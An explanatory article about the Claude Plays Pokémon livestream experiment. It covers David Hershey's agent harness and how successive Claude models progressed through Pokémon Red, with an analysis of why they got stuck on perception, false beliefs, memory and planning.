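# David Hershey's Claude Plays Pokémon and what it shows about AI agents on long tasks

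## Who David Hershey is and why he chose Pokémon

Claude Plays Pokémon is an experiment in which Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, plays the Game Boy game Pokémon Red without human control. David Hershey, an engineer at the company, started working on it as a side project in June 2024, and it has been streamed publicly on Twitch, a live video website, since February 2025. The first model on the stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, never finished the game, but Claude Opus 4.7 did in May 2026. In the meantime, engineers and many Pokémon fans got an unusually full view of how an AI agent behaves on a long task.

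An agent here is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools, receives the results and chooses its next action without a person directing each step. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that presses a button. The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software that carries out those calls, returns the results and stores the model's notes. A long-horizon task requires thousands of decisions that depend on earlier ones, so early mistakes and forgotten facts matter later.

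Long tasks soon reach the limit of the context window, the amount of text and images a model can process at once. In MLOps Community's podcast interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), Hershey said that Claude had taken 16,884 actions about three days into the stream. That meant roughly 16,000 screenshots, far more than would fit in the context window.

### A career in infrastructure

Before he worked on language models, Hershey worked on machine-learning infrastructure, the software engineers use to train models, supply them with data and run them. He has a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from the University of Michigan and a master's in computer science from Stanford, according to TWIML AI's *David Hershey*. He worked on Ford's machine-learning platform, then at the startup Determined AI, then at Tecton, where he helped customers set up feature stores, which manage the input data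 for models. The Org's *David Hershey* also lists him as a vice president at the investment firm Unusual Ventures for a period. He announced that move in Unusual Ventures' *Engineering the future* (2022), where he praised infrastructure as a way for engineers to multiply their own impact.

By early 2025, Hershey had been at Anthropic for about a year. He works on its Applied AI team, helping customers build agents on Claude. At the time of the MLOps Community interview, he also led a team working on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data for a particular job.

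For someone in that job, he was notably unenthusiastic about fine-tuning. He said he spent more time steering customers away from it than towards it, because it takes up engineers' time and because, in his experience, training on an average dataset makes a model worse more often than better. Waiting for a newer model can also bring the same improvement without the expense. He pointed out that Claude 3.5 Haiku roughly matched the benchmark results of a model Anthropic had released about eight months earlier, at a tenth of the cost. He usually told people to work first on the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, because it takes only minutes to change and test. He took the same approach with Pokémon, changing Claude's instructions and tools but not its training.

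### The game

Pokémon Red came out in Japan in 1996 and in the rest of the world in 1998. The player steers a boy, seen from above, who walks square by square through towns, forests, roads and caves. He catches wild creatures called Pokémon and carries up to six at a time. They fight other trainers' Pokémon and grow stronger as they win. Eight towns have a gym, and the player earns a badge by beating the gym's leader. With all eight badges, the player can go through a last cave, Victory Road, to the final battles against four strong trainers and then his rival. Winning those finishes the game. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze estimates that a human playthrough of the later remake, FireRed, takes about 25 hours.

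Pokémon battles are turn-based. The player chooses from a menu whether to attack, use an item, switch Pokémon or run away, and the game waits for the choice. A player can also stop for a minute before every step on the map without penalty, which suits a model that writes a paragraph of reasoning before it presses a button.

An agent has most of its trouble between battles. The caves are mazes of ladders and dead ends, and Mt. Moon, between the first and second gyms, has confused many children. To pass other obstacles, the player must first do something elsewhere. A small tree blocks a path until the player gets the move Cut and teaches it to a Pokémon. To get Flash, which lights up a dark tunnel, the player must catch ten species and then find a particular man in a particular building. A player may hear of such a condition in one line of dialogue and need it many hours later, which makes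 this children's game a long-horizon task.

### From side project to livestream

In Inc.'s *Anthropic’s Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* (2025), Hershey traced the idea to a YouTube video that had inspired people at Anthropic. The video's maker had trained a program to play Pokémon by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves over many attempts by earning rewards for progress. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* also credits Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 event in which viewers played Pokémon Red together by typing commands into a chat.

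A colleague at Anthropic had already connected Claude to Pokémon in a small test. Hershey took up the idea in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, and built a handful of harnesses for it. He also tried some published designs, including Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, but he preferred to write his own. He compared this to a graduate school assignment in which students had to write a machine-learning framework themselves, although a ready-made one had just come out. He credits that one assignment with about 30% of his understanding of machine learning.

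Progress was slow at first. Claude reached an early milestone when it left the hero's house and found Professor Oak, who gives the player his first Pokémon. Hershey told Engadget that even this had taken him "some ungodly number of hours". He posted clips to a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat, and joked that he had become Claude's social media manager. Diane Penn, who leads product research at Anthropic, told Inc. that more colleagues joined the channel every time Claude caught a Pokémon or won a battle.

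In October 2024 Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got a little further. Hershey thought about putting its play online but decided against it because, he said later, the model was still "pretty bad" and the show would have lasted perhaps 12 hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model Hershey thought worth showing. Anthropic announced it on 24 February 2025, and the company's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) included a chart of how far its successive models had progressed in the game, with three badges for the newest. When Hershey and a small team learned that Pokémon would be part of the announcement, they hurriedly put together a public stream. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is playing Pokémon on Twitch* reported that it went live on Tuesday, 25 February.

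Claude's rival in the game was named Waclaud, in the manner of the Nintendo villains Wario and Waluigi. Hershey admitted to Inc. that the staff had chosen the name in a poll and written it into the prompt, though viewers had been delighted to think Claude came up with it. In more serious cases too, what looks like the model's own behaviour may come from the people who set it up.

### Why a game, and why this one

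Hershey's first motive was to learn by building agents, as his most successful customers were doing. He chose Pokémon because he was a fan and thought he would go deeper into whatever was "the literal most fun". Watching Claude play also taught him things that a score would not. He has described reading enormous amounts of Claude's output about the game and learning its strengths and weaknesses from how it reacted to different prompts.

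Hershey's second reason was the way companies usually test language models. He mentioned MMLU and GPQA, two widely used sets of exam questions, in which a model answers a prompt and is marked right or wrong. Very few tests, he said, checked whether a model could take in new information, try something else and get further. Penn made the same point to The Information using the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, which she thinks does not measure how smart a person is.

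Ten hours of a model's work is hard to grade, since two experts may disagree about whether a long report is any good. Pokémon is easier to grade because the model has either beaten a gym leader or not, and beating one takes about ten hours. Hershey told Inc. that video games "happen to be structured in a way where progress is often measurable ..." People at Anthropic came to use the game, to some extent, to measure how well a model stays coherent over many hours.

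The badge count is a coarse measure, though, because one player may earn three badges by planning well and another by wandering about until something works. Telling them apart requires examining the play itself, which is much of what Hershey and his audience have done since.

He also valued that Anthropic had not trained Claude to play. When the MLOps Community host asked whether he would now simulate many games and use the data to improve the next model, he answered that the fun was in seeing how Claude handled an environment it had never been trained for. The stream was a test and a show, not training, despite the title of Tubefilter's *Anthropic is training its AI by having it play Pokemon on Twitch* (2025). In his May 2025 conference talk, *Claude plays Pokemon*, he said that he had not asked Anthropic's researchers to make the model better at reading Game Boy screens, because customers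 had no use for that and it would have made the game a poorer reflection of what they were getting.

Claude was not trained for the game, but it had picked up facts about it from its training text. Engadget noted that it knew the names of the gym leaders and the order in which the player meets them. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether Claude can act on a long task it has never practised, but a weaker test of whether it can find its way in a world it knows nothing about.

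Hershey wanted to see what the model would do unaided, which is also why he did not program a route. He could easily have written out the path from the first house to the last battle, and Claude would probably have finished, but that would have measured how well Claude follows a fixed list of instructions. "Claude is pretty good at that," he told Engadget. "I knew that. We all knew that." He wanted to give as little preparation and guidance as he could, though he had to give some, mostly because Claude saw the screen so poorly.

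He also seems to have liked the game's slow pace. Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine-written summary of his interview in Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon* (2025), lists nostalgia and the game's tolerance of inaction among his reasons for choosing it.

Anthropic had its own motive for showing the results, because the project was advertising as well as research. Penn told Inc. that the company was moving towards tests that more people could understand, and some viewers wrote in the chat that the stream had persuaded them to buy a Claude subscription. This motive is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's summary of the project, but the company also let anyone watch the failures, which advertisers don't normally do. Hershey himself didn't claim much for the game as a benchmark. He told Engadget that a small gain in skill might be enough for Claude to finish,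 after which the test would no longer be very interesting.

### Audience and press

Early in the stream, Claude was stuck in one spot for two days. Hershey counted about 1,500 viewers and was amazed that they stayed. He thought the appeal was the tension of watching Claude do something stupid for a long time and then solve the problem.

Reporters quickly compared Claude Plays Pokémon with Twitch Plays Pokémon. Engadget reports that 1.16 million people took part in the earlier event, and BGR's *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession* fondly recalled its 16-day run. The 2014 crowd finished the game in that time despite entering contradictory commands, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not finished it after more than a month.

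Some of the coverage simply mocked Claude's play. Landymore, in *One of the World’s Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck*, wrote that Claude had spent nearly 80 hours in Mt. Moon and that "literal children" had been beating the game for generations. Coombes, in *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*, gave beating a nearly 30-year-old game as an example of something AI could not do. The viewer's analysis *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* rated the play below a six-year-old's.

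Other writers were kinder about Claude getting stuck. Xataka On's *It May Seem Worrying That an AI Model Would Get Stuck* argued there was nothing to worry about, and Abram Brown of The Information remembered getting lost in Mt. Moon himself at eight. His memory is a useful response to the jokes because people who say any child can finish Pokémon tend to forget how long it took them.

A core of fans stayed for the whole fifteen months. They logged on Reddit how many steps (rounds of reasoning and then acting) each model needed to reach each point in the game. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people tried to predict when Claude would win. The forecasts for 2025 were much too hopeful, but from February 2026 most were for May or June, and Claude won in May. When Claude Opus 4.5 spent weeks searching the floors of an office tower, a fan named Kurukkoo wrote a sea shanty about the elevator.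 *On getting unstuck*, an essay written after the victory, recommends the song as catchy and calls the story of Claude's failures "frankly hilarious".

Hershey gave most of his interviews and talks about the project in its first three months. He spoke to The Information and Inc. in launch week. Latent Space published its interview with him on 4 March 2025, and MLOps Community published one on 20 March that was recorded within days of the launch. He also spoke to Ars Technica that March and to Engadget in April. In May he restarted the stream on stage at Code w/ Claude, Anthropic's developer conference, and took questions about how he had built it. Summify has a summary of another talk, which he gave at a hackathon devoted to the project.

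## Building the software that lets Claude play

Hershey told MLOps Community that he had stripped a lot of complexity out of his harness over time. By the time the stream began in February 2025, it was a simple loop with three tools.

### One turn of the loop

The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy on a computer. The harness can press the emulator's buttons, copy its screen and read its memory, where the game stores data such as the character's position.

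The harness must build a new prompt for each step because, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains, Claude cannot see anything from earlier calls unless the harness sends it again. In Hershey's loop, the prompt held tool descriptions, standing instructions, Claude's own notes, a summary of older play and the most recent steps in full. The instructions were mostly tips for using the tools, with a few reminders, such as to keep notes and not to trust what Claude already knew about Pokémon.

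Claude then reasoned in writing about the screen and finished by calling a tool, perhaps to press "up" twice and then A. The harness carried out the call and returned a new screenshot, along with game-state text read directly from the game's memory. The harness then checked whether the history held too many steps. If it did, the harness had Claude write a summary and cleared the rest. Finally, the harness saved the game, the notes and the history, and the next step began.

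Claude's 16,884 steps in about three days work out to roughly 235 an hour, or one every 15 seconds. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* estimates 10,000 steps per 40-hour working week, a similar rate of 250 an hour. It estimates that the run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges lasted about 35,000 steps, or perhaps 140 hours.

Hershey also published a starter version of *Claude plays Pokemon* for other programmers. It takes a screenshot, reads the game's memory, sends both to Claude and presses the buttons Claude chooses. It stops after ten steps unless the user asks for more. *Research Notes*, an anonymous programmer's post from April 2025, describes building on this code and running it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and with models from Google and OpenAI. Running it cost about $30 per 2,000 steps. At that rate, Claude's first three days on Twitch would have cost about $250, although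 the stream's fuller harness probably sent more text with each call.

### Seeing the screen and moving around

The first tool takes a list of button presses, with optional pauses. Choosing the right buttons was much harder, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw the screen so badly. It also saw only still screenshots. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes it as essentially blind between them and unable to hear when the character hit an obstacle, so it had to work out its position again after every move.

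Hershey gave Claude two kinds of help with this. The game-state text listed the character's location, coordinates, money, badges and items, along with the level, health and moves of each Pokémon on the team. A coloured grid over the screenshot marked walkable squares in cyan and blocked ones in red.

*Research Notes* suggests that the game-state text mattered a good deal, though Hershey called it pretty minor. Without a line of text naming the current town or cave, the models invented a location and acted on it. Even with the line, they often treated it as wrong until the programmer added a stern warning that it came straight from the game's memory. Without the coloured grid, they spent a long time trying to walk through walls.

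Hershey wanted to study long tasks, and a model that can't tell a wall from a path never gets far enough to be tested on them, which is a good reason for the software to read the game's memory. But human players don't get this help, and qingze, who compared nine open-source Pokémon harnesses, objects that it makes the model's achievement hard to separate from the engineer's. Only one of the nine showed the model only screenshots, and it gave the model no way to remember anything and stopped after 100 turns.

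Hershey found that Claude also had a poor sense of where its character stood relative to its destination, but did a little better if it could point to the destination. So the navigator lets Claude give the coordinates of a square on the current screen, then finds the shortest walkable route and presses the buttons. If no route exists, Claude gets an error message. The navigator cannot plan a route beyond the edge of the screen, so Claude has to find its own way through a cave.

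Hershey described the navigator as the only simplification he made for Claude, but the text and the grid also made the game easier. It is unclear how much the navigator helped. The programmer in *Research Notes* found that Claude almost never used it at first, because it didn't know which square was which. After coordinates were printed on the screenshot, Claude used the tool now and then, which mainly saved the humans some waiting. Yet the same post says that the navigator on the stream hid how bad the models were at getting around, since none of the three could do much more than walk in a straight line. Giving Claude only the buttons would have exposed that weakness, but 3.7 Sonnet saw the screen so poorly that it would also have spent many more hours walking into obstacles.

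### Summaries and notes

Screenshots and reasoning soon fill a context window. In the harness that qingze built in 2026, which also sent Claude a screenshot every turn, the history grew by about 1,000 tokens per turn. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and images take up tokens too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's context window held 200,000 tokens, so at that rate it would have filled in about 200 turns, or less than an hour of play on the stream.

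Hershey had Claude write a summary of what it had just done after every 30 steps. The harness then deleted those steps and started a new conversation with the summary at the top. Over three days and 16,884 steps, Claude wrote about 560 summaries, or one every eight minutes.

Frequent summaries also save money, because the harness sends the history again with every call. In a typical turn of qingze's run, Claude reread 18,683 tokens to add 1,071 new ones. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed and stored, but a history ten times as long would still cost ten times as much to reread.

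The drawback is that each summary draws on the one before it, so even rare omissions add up over a long chain. If Claude had a hypothetical 99% chance of carrying a particular fact from one summary to the next, the fact would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving ten hours, or 78 summaries. Its chance of surviving 560 summaries would be less than one in 250. Claude could try to put everything into every summary, but Hershey found that the summaries then became bloated.

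Hershey worked around this with the knowledge base, a set of notes in the prompt that the harness keeps when it clears the history. Claude can add, change and delete entries with its third tool. It kept sections on its current status, progress, objectives and inventory, and might record that electric attacks work well against water Pokémon or where it had found a shop. Hershey said he wasn't sure this was the best approach.

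Some engineers clear the conversation and pass a written handover to a fresh agent, which knows only what the handover contains. Anthropic did this in another harness for long tasks because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it detected that its context window was filling up, and summaries alone did not stop this. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets unnecessary.

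Summaries work better when a better model writes them. On BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room Anthropic gave it for summarizing. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

A second call to a language model, known as the critic, also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its notes. After each summary, the critic read the knowledge base and pointed out contradictions, gaps and outdated entries. It later reviewed Claude's actions too, to try to keep it from getting stuck. The programmer in *Research Notes* added a similar critic and found that it sometimes got the player out of a loop. This critic did more good than harm, but it occasionally picked up a false belief from the main conversation and repeated it, which is hard to avoid when the critic depends on the player's account of events.

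Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create as many files of notes as it wanted, usually to its detriment. When Hershey restarted the stream with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, he published a description of the rebuilt harness, which gave the model a single ready-made file. He considered this much better. With one file, a model can't scatter its notes or misplace them. Several files let it keep more notes, because it can open each file only when needed, but it has to organize them sensibly.

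Later models kept better notes. Anthropic compared the notes of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, including two nearly identical ones on caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files, sorted into folders, and had won three gym badges. Restricting a model to one file made sense when it kept notes badly, but by the time of Opus 4.7 Hershey had relaxed the limits on memory files.

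### Writing instructions and deleting them

Hershey's most common change when he tried a new model was to delete part of the prompt. He had filled it with what he called band-aids, warnings against the previous model's stupid mistakes. "If I just delete all the band aids, it's just way better," he told MLOps Community.

Hershey thought that a small weakness often holds a model back. A model may understand a spreadsheet but be useless with it because it keeps clicking on the wrong cell. Once a new model clicks on the right one, it can do the whole task, and any instructions written around the old weakness are no longer needed. He saw the same thing in Pokémon, where models differed enormously although some of their benchmark results looked similar.

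Old instructions can also do harm. Anthropic notes that every token added to a prompt takes up some of the model's attention. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the model of that name takes instructions literally, while earlier models read them loosely or skipped parts, so prompts written for those models may now produce odd results. The same goes for examples of good answers, long a standard part of such prompts. Simon Willison, a programmer who interviewed Anthropic staff in July 2026, reported that adding them is no longer best practice for models like Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

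But a weaker model may need a lot of coaching. The programmer in *Research Notes* gave the models a tool for labelling places on a map, but they used it properly only after aggressive instructions. When the prompt recommended a "depth-first search", a programming term for following one path to its end before trying another, Claude explored a forest more systematically but still lost confidence just short of the exit.

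qingze gave Fable 5 about 350 words of instructions, and every rule in them came from an earlier failure. One rule is to treat notes as guesses, because a smaller model had once written that it couldn't move in any direction and treated this as true for more than 1,800 turns.

New models can also need instructions that their predecessors did not. Opus 4 was so much better at keeping track of events that it noticed when it had spent 100 steps on a problem, and it seemed to get upset. The stream's operator told viewers that he had to work harder to convince it that nothing was wrong. Hershey's lesson is therefore that engineers should retest old instructions with each new model and expect to throw most of them out, not that prompts should always be short.

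Hershey steers customers away from fine-tuning partly because it is much slower to revise than a prompt, and one round may take weeks. If the model lacks some knowledge, an engineer can usually add it to the prompt. In his experience, many teams think they have reached the limit of prompting when they are only part of the way there. He expects them to be as careful with prompts as they would be in training a model, with proper test data and a record of each experiment.

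He makes exceptions for fine-tuning a model to read an unusual kind of document, keep to an output format or sort text into categories, and he has seen a decent number of teams succeed at this. Making a strong model better at a difficult task is much harder, and he calls it research rather than engineering. Most of his own fine-tuning work was of this harder kind, but he recommends it only to companies for which the last 5% of performance matters a great deal, perhaps because their product doesn't work without it.

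### Changes for later models

Hershey and his colleagues kept a public document of what they changed in the harness from model to model. Joshua Levine copied part of the entry for Claude Opus 4.5, which was playing in late 2025. Most of that excerpt concerns the navigator. Hershey added support for Surf, the move that carries the player across water, because Claude could now get far enough to use it. He also stopped the navigator from crossing floor tiles that spin the character across the room or teleport it. Until then, a route could cross one of these tiles without Claude being able to tell. The harness also began waiting for the character to stop spinning before it took a screenshot.

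*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, a December 2025 post, adds that Hershey removed a number of tailored prompts. According to the post, the changes to the spinning tiles made the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze full of them, easier but not trivial. The changes did help Claude, but they were partly a repair to the harness, which had been moving the character onto tiles Claude never chose.

Hershey added two tools for Opus 4.7, which finished the game. One enlarges part of the screen, and the other stores screenshots for later reference. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* suggests that the zoom tool may have been a response to Victory Road, the cave before the final battles, where the two previous models couldn't see the floor switches properly. Opus 4.7 could see them without zooming in, but it used the tool to make out which way the arrows pointed in the Team Rocket Hideout.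 In Cerulean City, Claude mistook a Pokémon Center for a shop and corrected itself by looking at a stored screenshot. According to the post, the two tools probably didn't decide the outcome.

Hershey also let Opus 4.7 press more buttons in a single step, including A several times in a row during conversations and menus. One viewer thought this mattered more than the zoom tool. Running away from a wild Pokémon now took fewer steps, so battles used up less of the history while Claude was working on a puzzle. A step in this run could therefore contain more play than a step in an earlier one.

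By the time of Opus 4.7, however, Hershey had removed the critic model, the hints that explained the visuals, and much of the general advice in the prompt. Claude won with more tools than 3.7 Sonnet had, but less guidance on how to play.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, which finished FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or game-state text, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic did not publish the harness, so qingze built one from the company's description and what was known of Hershey's. qingze's harness has a button tool, a page of notes and a summary every 20 turns. Using it, Fable 5 won its first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40, pressing an average of 3.3 buttons per call.

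## Finding out why Claude gets stuck

When Claude gets stuck, it usually walks around the same few rooms for hours or weeks, whatever the cause. But different causes need different remedies. A sharper image helps if Claude can't make out a door, but not if it has wrongly written in its notes that the door is locked.

Four questions narrow down why Claude got stuck. Did it see the thing it needed? Did it keep repeating and acting on a false belief despite evidence against it? Did it lose or corrupt its notes? Or did it have all the facts and still fail to plan? *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) sorts agents' failures on long tasks into seven categories, including false assumptions, planning errors and memory limitations, so most of these questions apply beyond Pokémon.

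Viewers can often tell why Claude is stuck by reading its written reasoning. But when Claude writes that it sees stairs where there are none, they can't tell from the text whether it misread the picture or guessed. A better test is to change one thing, such as a note or the picture, and see whether Claude starts making progress again. Hershey mostly left Claude alone on the stream, so most of the evidence comes from watching it play.

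### What Claude could see

The poor eyesight that Hershey described to MLOps Community was easy to demonstrate. The programmer in *Research Notes* asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draw a map of its surroundings in typed characters. When the game character was standing in tall grass in Viridian Forest, Claude drew an almost solid mass of trees. In the hero's bedroom, where the game begins, Claude and the Google and OpenAI models usually walked straight to the bed or a plant and said the stairs were there. They typically needed another 50 to 70 actions to stumble on the real stairs.

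Poor vision made Claude's stalls worse, but better vision alone would not have ended them. The same programmer also tried replacing the screenshot with a grid of walkable and blocked squares from the game's memory, and the models still couldn't turn it into a usable map of the area. *AgentOdyssey* (2026), which tests agents in text-only games, found similar problems. Its agents repeated nearly identical actions despite clear signs of failure, and their memories drifted from what had happened.

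By late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 saw much better, but a subtler problem appeared. To reach the gym in Celadon City, it had to cut down a small tree that was plainly on the screen. Instead, it spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling the building, trying to walk through walls and even cut through the roof. It then did other things for more than 13,000 steps. When it came back, it found the tree almost at once.

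The model and the tree were the same on both visits, so Opus 4.5 must have been able to recognize the tree all along. Viewers noticed that it tended to miss things when looking for something else, in this case an open path. In the Team Rocket Hideout, it could usually tell green boxes from the arrow tiles that spin the character, but it confused them when it was close to its goal. So an engineer who wants to know whether a model can see something should ask it in a fresh conversation as well as during play.

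### Mt. Moon and false beliefs

Hershey told Engadget that 3.7 Sonnet "spends less time stuck on assumptions" than earlier models. He said it would still make a guess and then play badly for hours because of it, but its predecessors would "kind of go on doing that forever".

*Research Notes* supports him by comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's o3 got the position of three Poké Balls in Professor Oak's laboratory slightly wrong, then searched the wrong spot for hundreds of actions. It tracked its conversation history better than the other models, so in this case it held on to the mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such errors too, but was noticeably more likely to stop and call its own earlier claims nonsense.

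On the stream's second run, in March 2025, Claude needed 69 or 78 hours, depending on the source, to get past Mt. Moon. At the stream's usual pace, that is about 16,000 to 18,000 steps. The maze caused part of the delay, but Claude also wrongly concluded that it could reach the next city without going through the cave. The road on both sides of the mountain is called Route 4, and Claude knew that Route 4 led to the city, so it searched a blank rock wall for the way.

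This belief led Claude to undo its own progress. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the game sends the player back to a Pokémon Center, where the Pokémon recover. Several times Claude wandered into the cave and got far towards the exit, then deliberately let its team faint so that it could go back outside and look for the path that didn't exist. It got through after the critic model pointed out that it was in a loop and Claude decided to try the cave again. Neither the picture nor the maze had changed, which suggests that the belief had caused much of the trouble.

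On the third run, Claude got stuck in the cave and again let its team faint, this time to escape. Engadget calls this one of Claude's more novel solutions, and it did get Claude out of the cave. But when Claude woke up at a nearby Pokémon Center, it wrongly concluded that it had got through Mt. Moon and deleted all its notes on the cave, even though it would need them for its next attempt. It could have checked its location in the game-state text.

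Opus 4.5 later got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps.

### Notes that were wrong or missing

Bad notes had already ended the stream's first run. By the end, the knowledge base was almost entirely false statements about how far Claude had got and what to do next, which led Claude to keep searching the southern wall of Cerulean City. The operator said some runs were just cursed and let viewers vote on whether to start again.

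*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an experiment that helps explain why a bad note is so hard to get rid of. The researchers took tasks that an agent had been completing successfully and altered entries in its memory at different points. When they changed an entry just after the agent had made its plan, the agent followed the false version. When they changed one halfway through a task, the agent often noticed, because the conversation still contained evidence against it. When they changed a fact after the harness had cleared the conversation that supported it, the agent never recovered. The researchers described these outcomes without measuring how often each occurred, but the explanation is convincing. An agent can check its notes against its history only while it still has that history, and Hershey's harness regularly cleared Claude's.

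A player can always go back and look again, but this was unusually laborious in the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where Claude had its longest stall. Each switch there opens some doors and closes others, often out of sight. Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in the mansion over several months. It couldn't work out which switches controlled which doors, and it kept writing down wrong answers that misled it on the next attempt. When it found the key it had come for, viewers attributed this to luck.

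To solve the mansion, a player has to press one switch, walk round to see what changed, and record both before pressing another. Recording failures properly also helps. *LAMB* (2026) studied agents doing simulated household chores and found that written summaries usually recorded that the agent had done something but often left out whether it had failed, or why. The researchers replaced the summaries with a numerical memory that held several guesses about the state of the house and revised them after each observation. Agents stopped retrying actions that had just failed, and the share of redundant actions fell by 17.7 percentage points, although agents rechecked familiar places slightly more often.

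Anthropic's post comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31 files with Claude Opus 4.6's ten acknowledges Hershey's help and quotes from the notes. Sonnet wrote down what characters in the game said, whether or not it was useful. One entry uses three lines to explain that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars and that only Weedle is poisonous. Opus kept a file of lessons from its own failures. One lesson was that the bag holds 20 items, so Opus should throw out what it didn't need before entering a dungeon. Another was that entering a maze of spinning tiles at a different point leads somewhere else.

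One of Opus 4.6's entries says that a wall is solid, lists the squares it tested and gives the step at which it finished, so a later Claude can tell what the claim rests on. *Don't Lose the Thread* suggests fixing corrupted notes with a similar kind of memory, one that records where each fact came from. By contrast, 3.7 Sonnet once noted in capitals that it had "THOROUGHLY" confirmed there was no way through a wall in Mt. Moon, but kept trying the wall whenever it saw it.

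Good notes are only useful to a model that acts on them. Viewers thought that 3.7 Sonnet rarely consulted its notes, and that it tended to explore places the notes mentioned often, which were the places it had already searched. Opus 4.5 was far better at following its own directions. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.6 won three badges and 3.5 Sonnet won none, but Opus 4.6 also saw and reasoned better, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from its notes.

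The programmer in *Research Notes* considered memory a less serious problem than navigation or the models' poor grasp of what was true. But those tests mostly covered the opening hours of the game, when there is less to remember. Even then, the models had no sense of how long anything had taken, so they often failed to write down the solution to a puzzle they had spent hours on.

### Failing to plan

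During launch week, Hershey told The Information that "optimal pathing is not what we're good at yet". He expected trouble in the Safari Zone, a park where the player can take only so many steps per visit.

The clearest early planning failure involved a required conversation, not a difficult route. One of 3.7 Sonnet's more promising runs ended because the model never realized it had to talk to Bill, a Pokémon researcher who lives north of Cerulean City, before the story could continue. It walked in circles, went into the same buildings again and complained that the game might be broken.

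Claude had probably read about Bill in its training text, but *Research Notes* found that models give such knowledge no more weight than whatever is in the conversation. All three models knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass outside town, yet they often mistook his assistant in the laboratory for him and spent hundreds of actions on the mistake. In Bill's case, a hint such as "look for someone you haven't spoken to" could have shown what was missing. If that had been enough, Claude had stopped trying new things, but if it had still needed Bill's name and address, it lacked a fact.

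Opus 4.5 searched the Safari Zone methodically in about 8,000 steps, which was better than Hershey had feared its predecessor would do. It collected the move Surf there but walked past a set of gold teeth, even though it had mentioned them earlier. The park's warden gives Strength in exchange for the teeth, a move that pushes boulders and is required to finish the game. Claude realized this much later and went back. The detour was quick because Claude had kept good notes on the route, so its memory made up for its poor planning in this case.

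*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) offers an explanation for this short-sightedness. It tested agents in fully predictable environments, so bad luck could not explain their failures. Agents that judged one step at a time soon made a short-sighted choice and rarely recovered. When agents compared whole sequences of future steps instead, they stayed on a correct path for longer and could recover from a first error wherever it came. Mistakes are easier to undo in Pokémon than in these tests, because a player can nearly always go back for what they missed. That may be why poor planning mostly just slowed Opus 4.5 down, and why its longest stalls also had other causes.

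### Silph Co.

All four weaknesses showed up in the headquarters of Silph Co., the office tower that inspired the sea shanty. The player needs the Card Key to open the doors inside, and it lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 took just over 50,000 steps to pick it up, after taking 29,000 to play the whole game up to that point.

Claude often failed to notice the key, and when it did, it tended to dismiss the key as an unimportant character. It didn't have to rely on the picture alone, because a small text label in the harness marked the object as a character or an item. Claude had also become convinced that items on the ground were worthless and that what it was looking for wasn't one of them. It walked past other items too. It couldn't keep track of so many floors, so it checked the same ones again and again. On one of these trips, it picked up the key for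 no apparent reason.

The false belief seems the most important of these causes. Claude had already decided to ignore the object, so it would have done so even with better eyesight. Better notes would have kept it from repeating the mistake on the same floor, but it would still have ignored the object the first time. A player who picks up everything will find the Card Key without knowing what it looks like.

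### The switches in Victory Road

Victory Road, the last cave, is the hardest case to diagnose. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both got stuck there. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in only about 30,000 steps, then stayed for months.

According to one account of the runs, neither model could see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles had too many squares for that, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch.

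Another observer of the same runs says that both models could see the switch as an odd-looking tile. They took it for decoration or for an item, and they showed little interest in items. Opus 4.6 sometimes suggested in its reasoning that the tile might be a switch and then pushed the boulder onto it on purpose. It once wrote down what a switch looked like. The note helped with the next puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its files. But Opus 4.6 rarely looked for the tile most likely to be the switch before it started pushing.

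If these details are right, Opus 4.6 could see the switches at least some of the time, because it couldn't have described a tile that it couldn't make out. But it may have seen them only occasionally, as Opus 4.5 did with the tree in Celadon City. Its search of every square doesn't show which, because it would have had to search that way whether it saw the switches only occasionally or dismissed them as decoration. Opus 4.7's success doesn't settle the question either, because Hershey had changed the harness as well as the model.

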